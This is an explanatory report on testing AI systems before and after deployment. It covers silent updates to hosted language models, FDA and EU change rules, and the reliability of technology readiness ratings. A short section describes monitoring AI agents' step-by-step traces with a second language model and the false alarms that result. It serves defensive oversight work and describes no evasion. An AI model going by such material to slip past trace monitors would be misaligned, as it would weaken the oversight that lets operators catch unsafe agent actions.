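Many companies build products on a language model that another company runs. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) explains that the provider can change the model, its safety rules or the servers without changing the address that customers use. Customers may then see lower accuracy, new refusals or output in a format their software can't read. They therefore face possible changes in the model as well as data drift.

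*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) summarises the studies that have looked for such changes. Chen, Zaharia and Zou compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and found large differences on several tasks. They also found that a single version gave a different answer 2.8 percent or 7.0 percent of the time when they repeated a question. A customer who runs a fixed set of questions every month should measure this background rate first, because smaller differences may mean nothing.

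In a more recent study, Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under the same model name. The balance between harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. With only two test dates, the study can't show when the change happened or whether it was gradual.

Frequent checks used to be expensive. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, found a cheap method. A language model chooses each token, a word or part of a word, according to a set of probabilities, and some services will report the logarithms of the highest ones. Even identical requests return slightly different numbers, so the method compares averages:

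1. Send the one-letter prompt "x" several times in each of two periods, and ask for a single token in reply.
2. Average the reported value for each possible token within each period.
3. Calculate the average absolute difference $S$ between the two sets of averages.
4. Shuffle the replies at random between the two periods many times and recalculate $S$ each time.

If few of the shuffled values are as large as the original $S$, the service has probably changed. In laboratory tests, the method could detect a single further step of training. Hourly checks would cost about $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with $146 and $332 for the two alternatives that Chauvin and colleagues tested.

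Chauvin and colleagues checked 189 services from ten providers every hour for more than four months and found 37 likely changes on 29 of them, or about 15 percent of the services. Their method can't distinguish an improvement from a decline, or a new model from new hardware, so a customer who gets an alarm still has to test whether the product works. It also requires a service that reports the model's output probabilities, and only 23 percent of the services they could reach through a large gateway did.

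Customers can reduce the problem of unannounced model changes by requesting a dated version of a model instead of a general name, and by logging which version answered. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) scored nine model providers on how well they disclose changes. All nine offered dated or numbered versions, but only two published a central list showing which version each general name currently pointed to. From May 2024, DeepSeek used the name "deepseek-chat" for several successive models.

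Seven of the nine providers published numerical safety results, but none gave outsiders a way to verify that the model in service was the one that produced those results. The providers scored 44 percent of the available points on average. One person scored them from public information and a colleague checked the evidence, so someone else might have scored a few items differently. For a readiness rating, the inability to verify the model matters more than the scores, because someone building a product on it can't confirm that it is still the model the assessors saw.

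### Monitoring agents

An agent's final answer may look fine even though something went wrong on the way. Naveed and colleagues give as examples needless loops, invalid instructions to a tool, and a correct answer reached through an unsafe action. Teams therefore log a trace, a record of every step that includes the agent's plans, the tools it used and what each returned. A second language model usually reads the traces because there are too many for people to check.

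Here too, when failures are rare, most flags can be false alarms. Suppose an agent does something seriously wrong in one of every 1,000 runs, and the monitoring model catches 80 percent of these runs but also flags 1 percent of the harmless ones. Out of 100,000 runs, it flags 80 bad ones and 999 harmless ones, so only about 7 percent of its flags are correct. Reviewers who have to read 1,079 traces to find 80 problems will soon be tempted to skim.

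According to Naveed and colleagues, software does most of the detection and alerting, but people still do much of the work of setting up monitors and investigating the results. The 94 sources most often mentioned difficulty tracing a fault to the right component (31 mentions), followed by unclear responsibilities and missing skills (30). None covered the whole system, from the incoming data to the effect on the business.

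### Medical devices after sale

US medical devices provide some of the best public data on what happens after release, because the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) publishes lists of AI devices, adverse event reports and recalls. Lin, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, linked these records for 691 devices cleared by July 2023. They found adverse event reports for 36 devices (5.2 percent), covering 458 malfunctions, 30 injuries and one death. Manufacturers had recalled 40 devices (5.8 percent), some of them several times.

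Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, extended the search to 903 devices and added safety notices from 18 European countries. They found no report in either source for 826 devices (91 percent), yet manufacturers had recalled 22 of these, more than half of the 43 recalled devices in the study. They matched reports by device and manufacturer name, so they may have missed some. Even so, the absence of a report is weak evidence that a device works well.

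The reporting system is also poorly suited to detecting drift. The recalls that Lin and colleagues describe mostly involved faults that a user could notice, such as a scanner that would not start or software that opened the wrong patient's images. A drop in accuracy from 90 to 85 percent is not visible in any single case, and a radiologist who disagrees with the model will probably overrule it without filing a report.

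Few manufacturers publish studies of how their AI devices perform after sale. Berkhout, van Wijngaarden and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalization of Artificial Intelligence Applications in the Intensive Care Unit*, cite a review in which only 9 percent of FDA-approved AI applications included a prospective study for surveillance after sale. The FDA had authorised 1,357 AI devices by December 2025, and Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, could link only 34 of them to a registered trial. They note that the FDA also has monitoring that it doesn't make public, so there may be more surveillance than these public figures suggest.

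In April 2026 the FDA refused a request to exempt some radiology software from review before sale, as Becker's Hospital Review reported in *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices*. The agency cited the limits of monitoring after sale among its reasons, and rejected manufacturers' own monitoring plans as a replacement for its review.

Many hospitals do their own monitoring. *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems* (Huang, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) analysed a national survey in which 58.1 percent of hospitals reported evaluating and monitoring models after introducing them in 2024. The answers were self-reported, and a yes could mean anything from an annual check to continuous monitoring. Hospitals' use of AI is growing quickly. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026)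 found that 81 percent of US hospitals used some form of AI in 2025, and that the share using generative AI had more than doubled in a year.

To detect a fall in a model's sensitivity from 80 to 70 percent, with the same error rates as before, a hospital needs about 109 patients who have the condition. If 5 percent of patients have it, staff would have to confirm the diagnoses of nearly 2,200 patients. A small hospital may not see that many suitable patients in a year, so it would have to pool its records with other hospitals that use the same version of the model.

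## Retesting after a change, and the rules that require it

Monitoring finds problems after users have run into them. When a team changes a system on purpose, it can rerun earlier tests to see what the change has broken before users run into problems. Engineers call this regression testing. For medical devices, weapons and some other uses, regulators also have rules about which changes a company must test or report.

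### What calls for a retest

| Event | Example | What may be different | What to test |
|---|---|---|---|
| New training data | The doorbell's maker adds winter photographs and retrains | Anything the model does | All stored cases, scored by slice, then a canary release |
| New model version | The maker switches to a smaller model for a cheaper chip | Anything the model does, plus speed and memory use | The same, plus load tests |
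| Changed prompt or tool | The maker rewords the instructions to a language model that writes the alerts | Wording, format, refusals, and the actions an agent can take | Format checks, graded answers, attacks |
| Supplier's silent update | A cloud company replaces that language model but keeps its name | Anything the supplier's model does | A fixed set of requests, each sent several times |
| New user group | Care homes start buying the doorbell | The visitors, and the cost of a mistake | New cases from care homes |
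| Drift alarm | The share of dark photographs jumps | The inputs or the correct answers | Recent cases with fresh labels |

A drift alarm or a move to new users does not change the software, so rerunning the old tests would only reproduce the old scores. The team has to collect new test cases.

In ordinary software, a programmer can often trace which functions depend on the altered lines and rerun only the tests for those. This is impossible inside a retrained model, because retraining can change all of its parameters at once. For example, training on more images of snow may also change how the model behaves in summer. Tracing still works outside the model. A change to the phone app doesn't require rescoring the model, but after a change to the camera's image compression, the team has to retest everything that uses the images.

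It makes sense to run the quick automatic tests on every change and save slower tests, such as trials with real users, for changes that pass. Every run should include the critical scenarios, however small the change. It should also include the cases behind past complaints, because an old fault can easily come back.

Teams also have to test changes together. For example, a new model may work on the old images and the old model may work on newly compressed images, but the new model may fail on the compressed images.

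### Why a better average is not enough

Suppose an update raises a model's accuracy from 90 to 92 percent. On 1,000 test cases, the two versions might compare like this:

| | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 850 | 50 |
| Old version wrong | 70 | 30 |

The update fixes 70 cases and breaks 50. The two versions would have the same averages if the update fixed 20 cases and broke none, or fixed 100 and broke 80. The team has to compare the versions case by case to count how many cases the update fixed and how many it broke.

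Users who relied on the 50 cases the update broke are worse off, and users as a group may be too. Suppose clerks have learned which kinds of document the old model misreads and check all of those by hand, catching all 100 of its errors. After the update they keep checking the same kinds of document, so they catch the 30 remaining errors and miss the 50 new ones. The model now makes 80 errors instead of 100, but 50 get past the clerks, up from zero.

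The average is also the harder thing to establish. Only the 120 cases on which the versions disagree show which one is better, and the gap between 70 and 50 is

$$z = \frac{70-50}{\sqrt{70+50}} \approx 1.8$$

standard deviations, just short of the 1.96 that statisticians usually require. A thousand cases are therefore not quite enough to show that the update helped overall, whereas anyone can read the 50 broken ones. If 40 of them show dark doorsteps, the maker has a specific fault to fix.

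With language models, some of the cases that a change appears to break will be noise. If a model has a 90 percent chance of answering each question correctly, independently on each run, then comparing two runs of the *same* version would show on average 9 percent of cases broken and 9 percent fixed (0.9 × 0.1 each). Testers should measure this background rate before comparing versions.

A release rule can then limit how many cases an update breaks, as well as set a standard for average performance. For example, a team might accept an update that breaks up to 1 percent of ordinary cases but none of the critical scenarios.

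### Why a test set wears out

A team that keeps scoring new versions on the same cases and releasing the best one is partly selecting for luck. Suppose it trains 20 versions that are all exactly 90 percent accurate and scores them on the same 1,000 cases. Chance alone gives each score a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.9 \times 0.1}{1000}} \approx 0.0095,$$

or about one percentage point. The best of 20 independent scores will be about 1.9 standard deviations too high on average, so the team would report nearly 92 percent without having improved anything. Versions of the same model tend to make the same mistakes, which makes the real effect smaller. It still grows with every version tried.

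Developers also learn from the test set directly. If they study the photographs the model got wrong and collect similar ones for training, the model will improve more on those cases than on doorsteps in general.

Teams can keep two test sets, because regression testing needs the same cases every time and an unbiased estimate of accuracy needs cases the developers have never seen. Developers may study the regression set as much as they like, since its purpose is to show what has broken. Someone outside the development team holds the other set, uses it to score only release candidates, and regularly replaces some of its cases.

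### The FDA's change control plans

Under US law, the maker of a medical device generally has to apply to the FDA again before making a change that could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness. A maker that often retrains its model could therefore have to submit many applications. In December 2022 Congress provided an alternative, the predetermined change control plan, which the maker submits with its application for the device. If the FDA authorises both, the maker can make the changes in the plan without applying again.

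The agency's current advice for AI is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), which updates a version from December 2024. It isn't binding, although the duty to apply is. A plan has three parts:

- The *description of modifications* lists a small number of specific changes. It gives their expected frequency, whether software or people will make them, and whether every device will get the same update.
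- The *modification protocol* explains how the maker will collect data, retrain, test and release, with pass marks fixed beforehand. It also names whatever triggers retraining, such as drift, a date or a certain amount of new data.
- The *impact assessment* weighs the benefits and risks of each change alone and of all the changes together.

One of the FDA's hypothetical examples is software that sounds an alarm when an intensive-care patient becomes unstable. Its maker wants to retrain it to raise fewer false alarms. The plan requires a significant fall in false alarms and sensitivity within a set margin of the original device's.

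The agency leaves the numbers blank. Suppose the original device detects 90 percent of episodes and the plan allows a loss of up to 3 points, so the floor is 87 percent. The retrained model detects 89 percent in testing. If the test covered about 1,700 episodes, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 87.5 to 90.5, and the update passes. If it covered only 400, the interval runs from about 86 to 92, and the update fails because the true loss could exceed 3 points. If the update passes, the maker revises the label, informs users and records the change.

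The margin in this example is measured from the original device, so successive updates can't each lose 3 points. More generally, the agency wants makers to compare each new version with both the original and the version just before it, and to test anything the change might have unintentionally affected.

In a second version of the example, the retrained model turns out to predict instability before it begins. The plan included neither this claim nor a method of testing it, so the maker has to apply before advertising the improvement. In another example, about software for ventilator settings, the plan did list the change, but the maker still needs a new application because it had to determine the correct answers differently from the way its protocol described. Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, point to the agency's flowchart for such decisions.

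If a maker departs from its plan, the device it sells is generally adulterated and misbranded under the law, and the agency can go to court to stop the sales or have the device seized.

The FDA approves the method for making changes under a plan in advance and does not intend to review again whether each change was adequate. Makers judge their own results, so the rules on failed tests are important. A maker must record a failure it cannot resolve and drop the change. It may test again if an investigation traces the failure to something unrelated to the plan. That is reasonable after a corrupted data file, for example, but each retry gives an ineffective update another chance to pass. An update with no real benefit that has a 5 percent chance of passing one test has a 23 percent chance of passing at least one of five. The agency also asks makers who plan to reuse test data how they will keep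 developers from learning too much about it.

### What the FDA has not settled

The FDA's broader guidance on the whole lifecycle of AI devices has been a draft since January 2025. Finishing it is one of the agency's top priorities for the fiscal year ending in September 2027 (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*). In the draft, the FDA recommends that makers' risk assessments cover maintaining performance over time. If a device is safe only when its users monitor it, the label should tell them how. The agency also wants test data that are independent of the training data, for example from entirely different clinics. A separate FDA draft would offer change control plans for devices in general.

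These documents fit poorly with a device built on another company's language model, because a maker can plan only the changes it controls. In August 2026 the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI and asked for comments. The paper contains 26 questions and is neither draft nor final guidance (Lenz, 2026). Lawyers at Katten say makers may have to monitor the supplier's underlying model as well as their own. Suppliers might file information about their models with the agency, but device makers would still have to show that their products are safe (Applied Clinical Trials, 2026).

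In September 2025, the agency had already asked what should trigger a reassessment of a device in use, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring. It has not yet said how a maker should treat a supplier's unannounced update.

### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act puts most of its testing duties on the providers of high-risk systems, meaning the companies that develop the systems or sell them under their own names. High-risk systems include software for hiring or credit scoring, and AI that serves as a safety component in certain regulated products. Before selling such a system, the provider must complete a conformity assessment, a check against the Act's requirements that many providers may carry out themselves.

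After sale, the provider must follow a written plan to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its life. It must report serious incidents to the authorities, usually within 15 days of learning of them. Organisations that use the system must also monitor it and tell the provider about risks.

A *substantial modification* requires a new conformity assessment. The term means a change after release that the provider did not foresee in the original assessment and that affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. If a system keeps learning in service, changes that the provider specified and documented in advance do not count as substantial modifications. This exemption is similar to an FDA change control plan. A customer that substantially modifies a high-risk system takes on the provider's duties.

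Most of this does not apply yet. The high-risk requirements were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed them. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. The requirements will now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those embedded in products, according to Leaseurope, the European leasing federation. Slovenia's regulator AKOS confirms the first date.

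There is some doubt about when the monitoring duties start to apply. Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology rules, lists the duties to monitor and to report incidents as applying since 2 August 2026 to AI in certain regulated products. If that is right, providers must already monitor whether their systems meet requirements that will not bind them until 2028, so the monitoring duty requires little of them for now.

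Systems on the market before the new dates will generally have to meet the high-risk requirements only if their design later changes significantly. This gives companies a reason not to update an old model, even when retraining would help.

### Weapons and international standards

The Pentagon's clearest rule on retesting, the January 2023 version of Directive 3000.09, requires verification and testing of any change made to an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon after its initial operational test. Testers must run regression tests, automated where feasible, to confirm that critical safety features still work. If the change gives the weapon a new operating state, they must test that state too. Pentagon Manual 5000.101, from December 2024, covers operational testing of AI-enabled systems more broadly.

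Two international standards also cover changes. ISO/IEC 5338, from 2023, describes the lifecycle of an AI system and includes continuous validation, in which a team keeps checking that a model in service still performs well. ISO/IEC 42001, from the same year, sets requirements for how an organisation manages AI, including that it repeat its risk assessments at planned intervals and when significant changes occur. Both standards are voluntary unless a contract or a law makes them compulsory.

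Regulators ask about the change itself, particularly whether it stays within already approved limits. The FDA's plans, the AI Act, the Pentagon's directive and the two standards do not tie retesting to readiness levels. Even the Pentagon, which looks for level 6 at Milestone B, does not reopen that decision after a software update.

### The cost of retesting

Retesting can take a lot of work. If a hospital supplier retrained a model every night and collected 250 fresh labels each time, it would need about 91,000 labels a year. At two minutes each, that is about 3,000 hours of a clinician's time. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, warned in its *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) that a framework that was too strict or too lax could delay patients' access to useful tools and discourage investment. EU lawmakers gave a similar reason for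 their postponement, saying that delays in technical standards and national assessment bodies had made compliance harder than expected.

Advance approval addresses much of this objection. The regulator reviews one plan instead of dozens of updates, and the supplier can run automatic tests every night at little cost. If the supplier collected fresh labels only once a month, it would need 3,000 a year, which would take about 100 hours of work. Under the plan, nightly updates would have to stop whenever an automatic test failed.

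The same approach would suit MLTRL, whose switchback rule, read literally, has no exception for routine retraining. A scale could let a system keep its level after a change that stays within approved limits and passes the tests, and lower the level after any other change.

Advance approval works less well for changes that nobody can describe beforehand. The FDA wants plans to list a few specific changes that the maker can test, and retraining on more data from the same kind of scanner fits that requirement. A new general-purpose language model may differ from the old one in many ways, and the company building on it may not know most of them.

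### Two months between versions

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra about two months after GPT-6 Astra. At that pace, a company that adopts every version has about two months to test each one before the next arrives. A lender that waits a year to learn which borrowers default would go through about six versions before it had a full set of outcomes for the first. It would have to test new versions on old loans, and those records don't show whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid.

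Rule-making is even slower. By October 2026, the FDA's lifecycle guidance had been a draft for 21 months, long enough for about ten versions at the same rate.

Companies can stay on a dated version until its successor passes their tests, as long as the supplier keeps the old one running. If new versions come out about every two months and a full retest takes six weeks, a company that adopts every version will spend most of the year testing. Adopting every third version would leave about six months between changes, but users would wait longer for any safety fixes in the skipped versions.

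## Whether raters agree on a level

Two engineers can read the same test report and give the technology different levels. After a trial of the doorbell camera in three employees' homes, one engineer might call the homes an operational environment and rate the camera 7, while the other might call them only a relevant environment and rate it 6.

If ratings depend heavily on who gives them, they cannot predict much. A reliability coefficient $r$ is the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between the technologies rather than from the raters. If the raters' errors are random, the correlation between a rating and any later outcome can't exceed $\sqrt{r}$. With $r = 0.25$, the limit is 0.5, even if true readiness completely determined the outcome. High agreement doesn't prove that ratings are right, because raters can all make the same mistake.

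### Exact agreement, near misses and kappa

Exact agreement is the share of cases in which two raters give the same level. Agreement within one level also counts near misses. Both can be high by luck, especially if the raters use only a few levels. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if each rater had assigned levels at random, in the same proportions they actually used. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

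Vasquez and colleagues had a language model rate ten graduate theses on NASA's original scale and then on their own unified scale. The average was 4.7 both times, but the two ratings matched for only three theses. On NASA's scale the model gave level 4 to five theses, level 5 to three and level 6 to two. On the unified scale it gave level 5 to eight theses, and levels 3 and 4 to one each. So

$$p_e = 0.5 \times 0.1 + 0.3 \times 0.8 = 0.29, \qquad \kappa = \frac{0.30 - 0.29}{1 - 0.29} \approx 0.01.$$

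Nine of the ten pairs of ratings were within one level of each other, which is no better than chance. If the ratings had been shuffled at random, 93 percent of pairs would have been that close on average.

### Language models as raters

Vasquez and colleagues rated the same theses in four ways:

| Scale | Rater | Mean level | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| NASA's original | Single model | 4.7 | 4 to 6 |
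| European version for AI | Single model | 6.2 | 4 to 7 |
| Unified scale | Single model | 4.7 | 3 to 5 |
| Unified scale | Panel | 4.5 | 3 to 5 |

Nine of the ten theses got a higher level with the European version than with the original, and six of them got level 7. In one of those six, the algorithm was tested on a single real object with a real camera. The model rated that thesis 7 even though its output described one object as weak evidence.

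Vasquez and colleagues call this inflation, because student theses are rarely one step from deployment. They are probably right, but they had no expert ratings for comparison, so their experiment shows that the scales disagree but not which one is wrong. They also ran only one model with one random seed, and another run might have changed some of the levels.

On the unified scale, the panel and the single model agreed on eight of the ten theses. This agreement is weak support for either set of ratings, since the same language model played every role on the panel.

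According to Vasquez and colleagues, Betancourt and colleagues did have expert ratings. They fine-tuned two language models on about 2,500 examples to build an assistant that determines a technology's readiness level through conversation. The assistant matched the experts exactly on four of eight real prototypes and came within one level on three more. With so few prototypes, the true rate of exact matches could be from about 16 to 84 percent.

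### People as raters

Human raters do not necessarily agree any better. In *A Generalized Technology Readiness Level Scale for Measuring Technology Maturity*, Townes rewrote NASA's definitions for university offices that license inventions, and added a level 0 and worked examples. Volunteers read one- or two-page summaries of ten technologies and rated each technology twice, at least two weeks apart. Four people completed both rounds.

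In the first round, five volunteers rated one technology 2, 3, 5, 5 and 9. Among the four who finished, pairs of raters agreed exactly 10 percent of the time and came within one level 28 percent of the time. Picking at random from ten levels would give the same rates on average. In the second round, exact agreement rose to 23 percent and agreement within one level rose to 43 percent.

Raters were more consistent with themselves than with each other. They repeated their own earlier rating 35 percent of the time and came within one level of it 68 percent of the time. One rater never changed a rating by more than one level, while another changed the ratings of three technologies by five levels each.

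Townes concludes that the new wording shows promise for reducing differences between raters, but the pilot can't show this because nobody rated the same technologies on NASA's scale. The raters also had little training, which made the pilot a hard test of the reworded scale, and none of the six university licensing staff Townes invited took part.

Salvador-Carulla, Woods and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptation of the technology readiness levels for impact assessment in implementation sciences*, reported much better agreement. They adapted the scale to health and social programmes, and seven raters used it on six real projects. The team then clarified the checklist and the project summaries, and ten raters, including four from the first round, repeated the exercise. Reliability rose from 0.70 to 0.90.

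However, those figures describe the average of all the raters, whereas Townes reports the reliability of one rater. Averaging cancels out some individual errors. If one rater has reliability $r$, the average of $k$ raters has

$$R_k = \frac{k r}{1 + (k-1) r},$$

and solving this for $r$ puts the two studies on the same footing:

| Study | Raters | Reported reliability | Reliability of one rater |
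|---|---|---|---|
| Townes, round 1 | 4 | −0.14 | −0.14 |
| Townes, round 2 | 4 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Salvador-Carulla and colleagues, round 1 | 7 | 0.70 | 0.25 |
| Salvador-Carulla and colleagues, round 2 | 10 | 0.90 | 0.47 |

A reliability below zero means raters disagreed about each technology at least as much as the technologies differed from one another. With a reliability of 0.21, the correlation between one person's rating and a later outcome can be at most about 0.46, and with 0.47 it can be at most about 0.69. All four estimates are imprecise because the studies were small.

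Most published ratings come with no check of whether raters agree. Salvador-Carulla and colleagues found 11 earlier health studies that had used readiness levels. Four were literature reviews whose authors assigned the levels themselves, and none of the four tested the ratings. *Validating Digital Scribes*, a review of software that drafts notes from medical consultations, uses a version of the scale that merges levels 3 and 4, which removes one boundary that raters could disagree about.

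Townes suggests merging more levels, leaving five. Combining the second-round ratings this way would raise exact agreement from 23 to 28 percent, but the agreement expected by chance would double from 10 to 20 percent. Shorter scales therefore look more reliable than they are, unless new level descriptions also help raters choose.

### What arithmetic the levels allow

Readiness levels are ranks. Level 6 is ahead of level 5, but the steps between levels are not necessarily equal. Townes points out that readiness has no unit. Analysts can validly take the lowest, highest or middle of a set of ranks, or count how many reach a threshold, but adding, averaging or multiplying ranks assumes equal steps.

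Averages can hide a weak part, which is the main argument for the minimum rule. Parts at levels 9, 9 and 3, for example, have a mean of 7. The ranking of two projects by average can also depend on how the levels are numbered. Suppose project A has two parts at level 5, and project B has one at level 3 and one at level 8. B is ahead, with a mean of 5.5 to A's 5. If the step from 3 to 4 usually takes as much work as three ordinary steps, the agency might renumber the levels 1, 2, 3, 6, 7, 8, 9, 10 and 11. The levels keep their order, but A is now ahead, with a mean of 7 to B's 6.5.

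Level 6 would mean twice as much readiness as level 3 only if the scale had a zero point and equal steps. Townes suggests that adding a level 0 gives the scale some of the qualities of a ratio measurement, but it doesn't make the steps equal. Vasquez and colleagues' finding that nine of the ten theses rated higher on the European version needs only the order of the levels, but the 1.5-level gap they report between the means also assumes equal steps. The reliability coefficients above make the same assumption, so they are only approximate.

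### The System Readiness Level

Practitioners want a readiness level for a whole system because its parts depend on one another. In *Technology readiness levels: Shortcomings and improvement opportunities*, Olechowski, Eppinger and colleagues (2020) interviewed 19 employees of seven organisations and identified 15 difficulties with the scale, which they grouped under system complexity, planning and review, and the validity of assessments. In a follow-up survey, practitioners ranked the system complexity problems as the most critical.

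Sauser and colleagues proposed the System Readiness Level in 2006 to deal with this. It combines the readiness of each part with an integration readiness level, which rates how well two parts work together. GAO includes tables of both scales in its assessment guide. Divide all the levels by 9, so that they run up to 1. If $T_j$ is the readiness of part $j$ and $I_{ij}$ is the integration level between parts $i$ and $j$, the score for part $i$ and the score for a system of $n$ parts are

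$$S_i = \frac{1}{m_i}\sum_j I_{ij}\,T_j, \qquad S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i S_i.$$

A part's integration with itself counts as 1, integration between unconnected parts counts as 0, and $m_i$ is the number of connections part $i$ has, including the one with itself.

Suppose the doorbell's maker replaces its proven model with an experimental one at level 3. The camera and the app are at level 9. Each exchanges data with the model through a connection that has worked for years and is also at level 9. The camera and the app are not directly connected to each other.

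| Part | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Camera | (1 + 0.33) / 2 | 0.67 |
| App | (1 + 0.33) / 2 | 0.67 |
| Model | (0.33 + 1 + 1) / 3 | 0.78 |
| Whole system | Average of the three | 0.70 |

The experimental model gets the highest score of the three because it has two mature neighbours. The system scores 0.70, equivalent to a little over level 6, although the model has only passed laboratory tests of its basic function.

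The systems engineer Edouard Kujawski objected that the index multiplies and averages ranks as if they were measurements. McConkie and colleagues also criticised the calculation on mathematical grounds in *Mathematical Properties of System Readiness Levels* (2013). Defenders reply that the index is meant to track one system's development and highlight weak connections, not to compare different systems.

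That answers part of the objection, because a manager who follows a single system at least applies the same formula each time. But the score can rise while the most serious problem remains. If the connections had improved from level 6 to 9 while the model stayed at 3, the doorbell's score would have risen from 0.59 to 0.70. The ratings of the parts and connections are useful without being multiplied together, and a manager can read them in a table. The minimum rule requires only that the ratings can be ranked, and it would rate this doorbell 3.

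### Why ratings tend to be too high

A developer who needs level 6 to win a contract has a reason to read the evidence generously, but ratings near a threshold can be too high even when everyone is honest. Suppose 100 projects are at level 5 and 100 are at level 6, and a funder requires level 6. Assessors give the right level half the time, one level too high a quarter of the time, and one level too low a quarter of the time. The funder accepts 75 of the level 6 projects and 25 of the level 5 projects, so a quarter of the projects it funds are below the required level.

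If applicants can ask three assessors and submit the highest rating, about 98 of the projects at level 6 and 58 of those at level 5 pass. More than a third of the accepted projects are then not ready, even though every assessor was honest.

### Making ratings more dependable

Rules about evidence leave assessors less to interpret. *Measuring the maturity of a technology*, guidance from the US weapons laboratory Sandia National Laboratories, has assessors answer questions with unambiguous criteria. Vasquez and colleagues tell their models to ignore planned work, to choose the lower level when in doubt, and not to credit a project with the maturity of a pretrained model it uses. Choosing the lower level in doubtful cases makes ratings more consistent, but it makes some of them too low.

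In *Development of a Knowledge Readiness Level Framework for Medical Research*, Engel, Silberglitt and colleagues (2019) have raters first decide whether a finding comes from basic research, work with human subjects or real-world use, and then choose one of three levels within that stage. They reported that this method was reliable in tests on publications and research proposals, and warned that a mature finding does not necessarily improve anyone's health.

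Independent assessors have less reason to favour a project, but their ratings can still be inaccurate. In *Assessor Agreement in Rating SPICE Processes*, a study of ratings for software development practices, pairs of assessors rated 15 processes, and their agreement on six fell below the study's benchmark. In three of those six, the cause was systematic bias by one assessor, either internal or external to the organisation.

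Using several raters reduces random error. At the single-rater reliability of 0.47 implied by the second health study, averaging the levels of about five independent raters would bring reliability to 0.8. At Townes's 0.21, it would take about 15. Raters should write down their levels before discussing them, or one confident person may sway the rest. The median is a safer summary than the mean because it depends only on the order of the levels. Adding raters does not reduce a bias they all share.

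Reporting the uncertainty in ratings would also help. Peters, Doskey and Moreland (2017), in *Technology Maturity Assessments and Confidence Intervals*, used simulation to calculate confidence intervals for ratings made when a project moves from planning to building. They found no significant difference in the spread of ratings between new technologies and heritage ones, which already have a service record. Heritage technologies ought to be easier to rate, so this supports GAO's advice not to take their readiness for granted, although failing to find a difference doesn't prove there is none. If a project must be at level 6 and its interval runs from level 5 to level 7, a funder could ask for another test before committing the money.

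## Readiness ratings and outcomes in defence and space programmes

Defence and space agencies have the longest record of readiness ratings paired with later results. Most of their programmes built aircraft, satellites, ships or weapons, and few involved machine learning. The record is still useful for testing predictive validity, meaning how well a rating forecasts later results.

### GAO's 23 technologies

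In *Best Practices* (1999), GAO based its advice to adopt the readiness scale on 23 technologies, 19 from five weapon programmes and four from Ford and the satellite maker Hughes. GAO asked the managers of each technology what level the technology had reached when a product programme took it on, and the answers ranged from 2 to 9. It had cost and schedule results for only four products, which used 13 of the technologies.

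| Product | Levels of its new technologies at the start | Cost growth | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comanche helicopter | 3, 3, 3, 5, 5 | 101 percent | 120 percent |
| BAT anti-tank munition | 2, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 88 percent | 62 percent |
| Hughes HS-702 satellite | 6 | None | None |
| Ford's Jaguar | 8, 8 | None | None |

The two products with the least mature technologies were the two that overran, but with four products that would happen by chance one time in six. Both overruns were also Army programmes, while both successes came from companies GAO had chosen because they were known for developing products quickly. The effect of readiness therefore can't be separated from other differences between the Army and those companies. GAO also noted that changes in scope, funding and pace had added to the Comanche's costs.

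The comparison is fairer for the Comanche, because technologies at different levels went into the same helicopter. The rotor and engine started at level 5 and added little to the overruns. The infrared sensor for night flying and the integrated avionics started at level 3, and about ten years later neither had got past level 5.

The managers gave their ratings in hindsight. Someone who knows that a technology caused years of trouble may remember it as less mature than it seemed at the time, which would make the scale look more predictive than it is.

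### Delays in NASA programmes

*Technology Readiness Level, Schedule Risk and Slippage in Spacecraft Design* (Dubos, Saleh and Braun, 2007) studied 28 NASA programmes and measured slippage as extra time divided by the original schedule, so a programme planned for four years that takes six slips by 50 percent.

| Level at the start | Average slippage |
|---|---|
| 4 | 78 percent |
| 5 | 57 percent |
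| 6 | 20 percent |
| 7 | 19 percent |
| 8 | 7 percent |

They then fitted a curve, in which $L$ is the level:

$$\text{average slippage} = 8.29\,e^{-0.56L}.$$

The curve's $R^2$, the share of variation it explains, is 0.94. But the curve is fitted to five averages rather than the 28 individual programmes, and averaging removes most of the differences between programmes at the same level. At every level, including level 4, at least one programme finished almost on time.

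Dubos and colleagues also estimated how widely slippage varied within each level. If each level had the same number of programmes, their estimates imply a variance of about 0.072 between levels and 0.080 within them. The level would then account for

$$\frac{0.072}{0.072 + 0.080} \approx 47 \text{ percent}$$

of the variation between individual programmes. That is still a strong relationship for a single number, but much weaker than 0.94 suggests. Other analyses have found less. El-Khoury and Kenley (2014), in *An Assumptions-Based Framework for TRL-Based Cost and Schedule Models*, report that the risk analyst Edmund Conrow repeated the calculations and got adjusted $R^2$ values of 0.52 and 0.02. Conrow's own regression on the NASA data gave 0.26.

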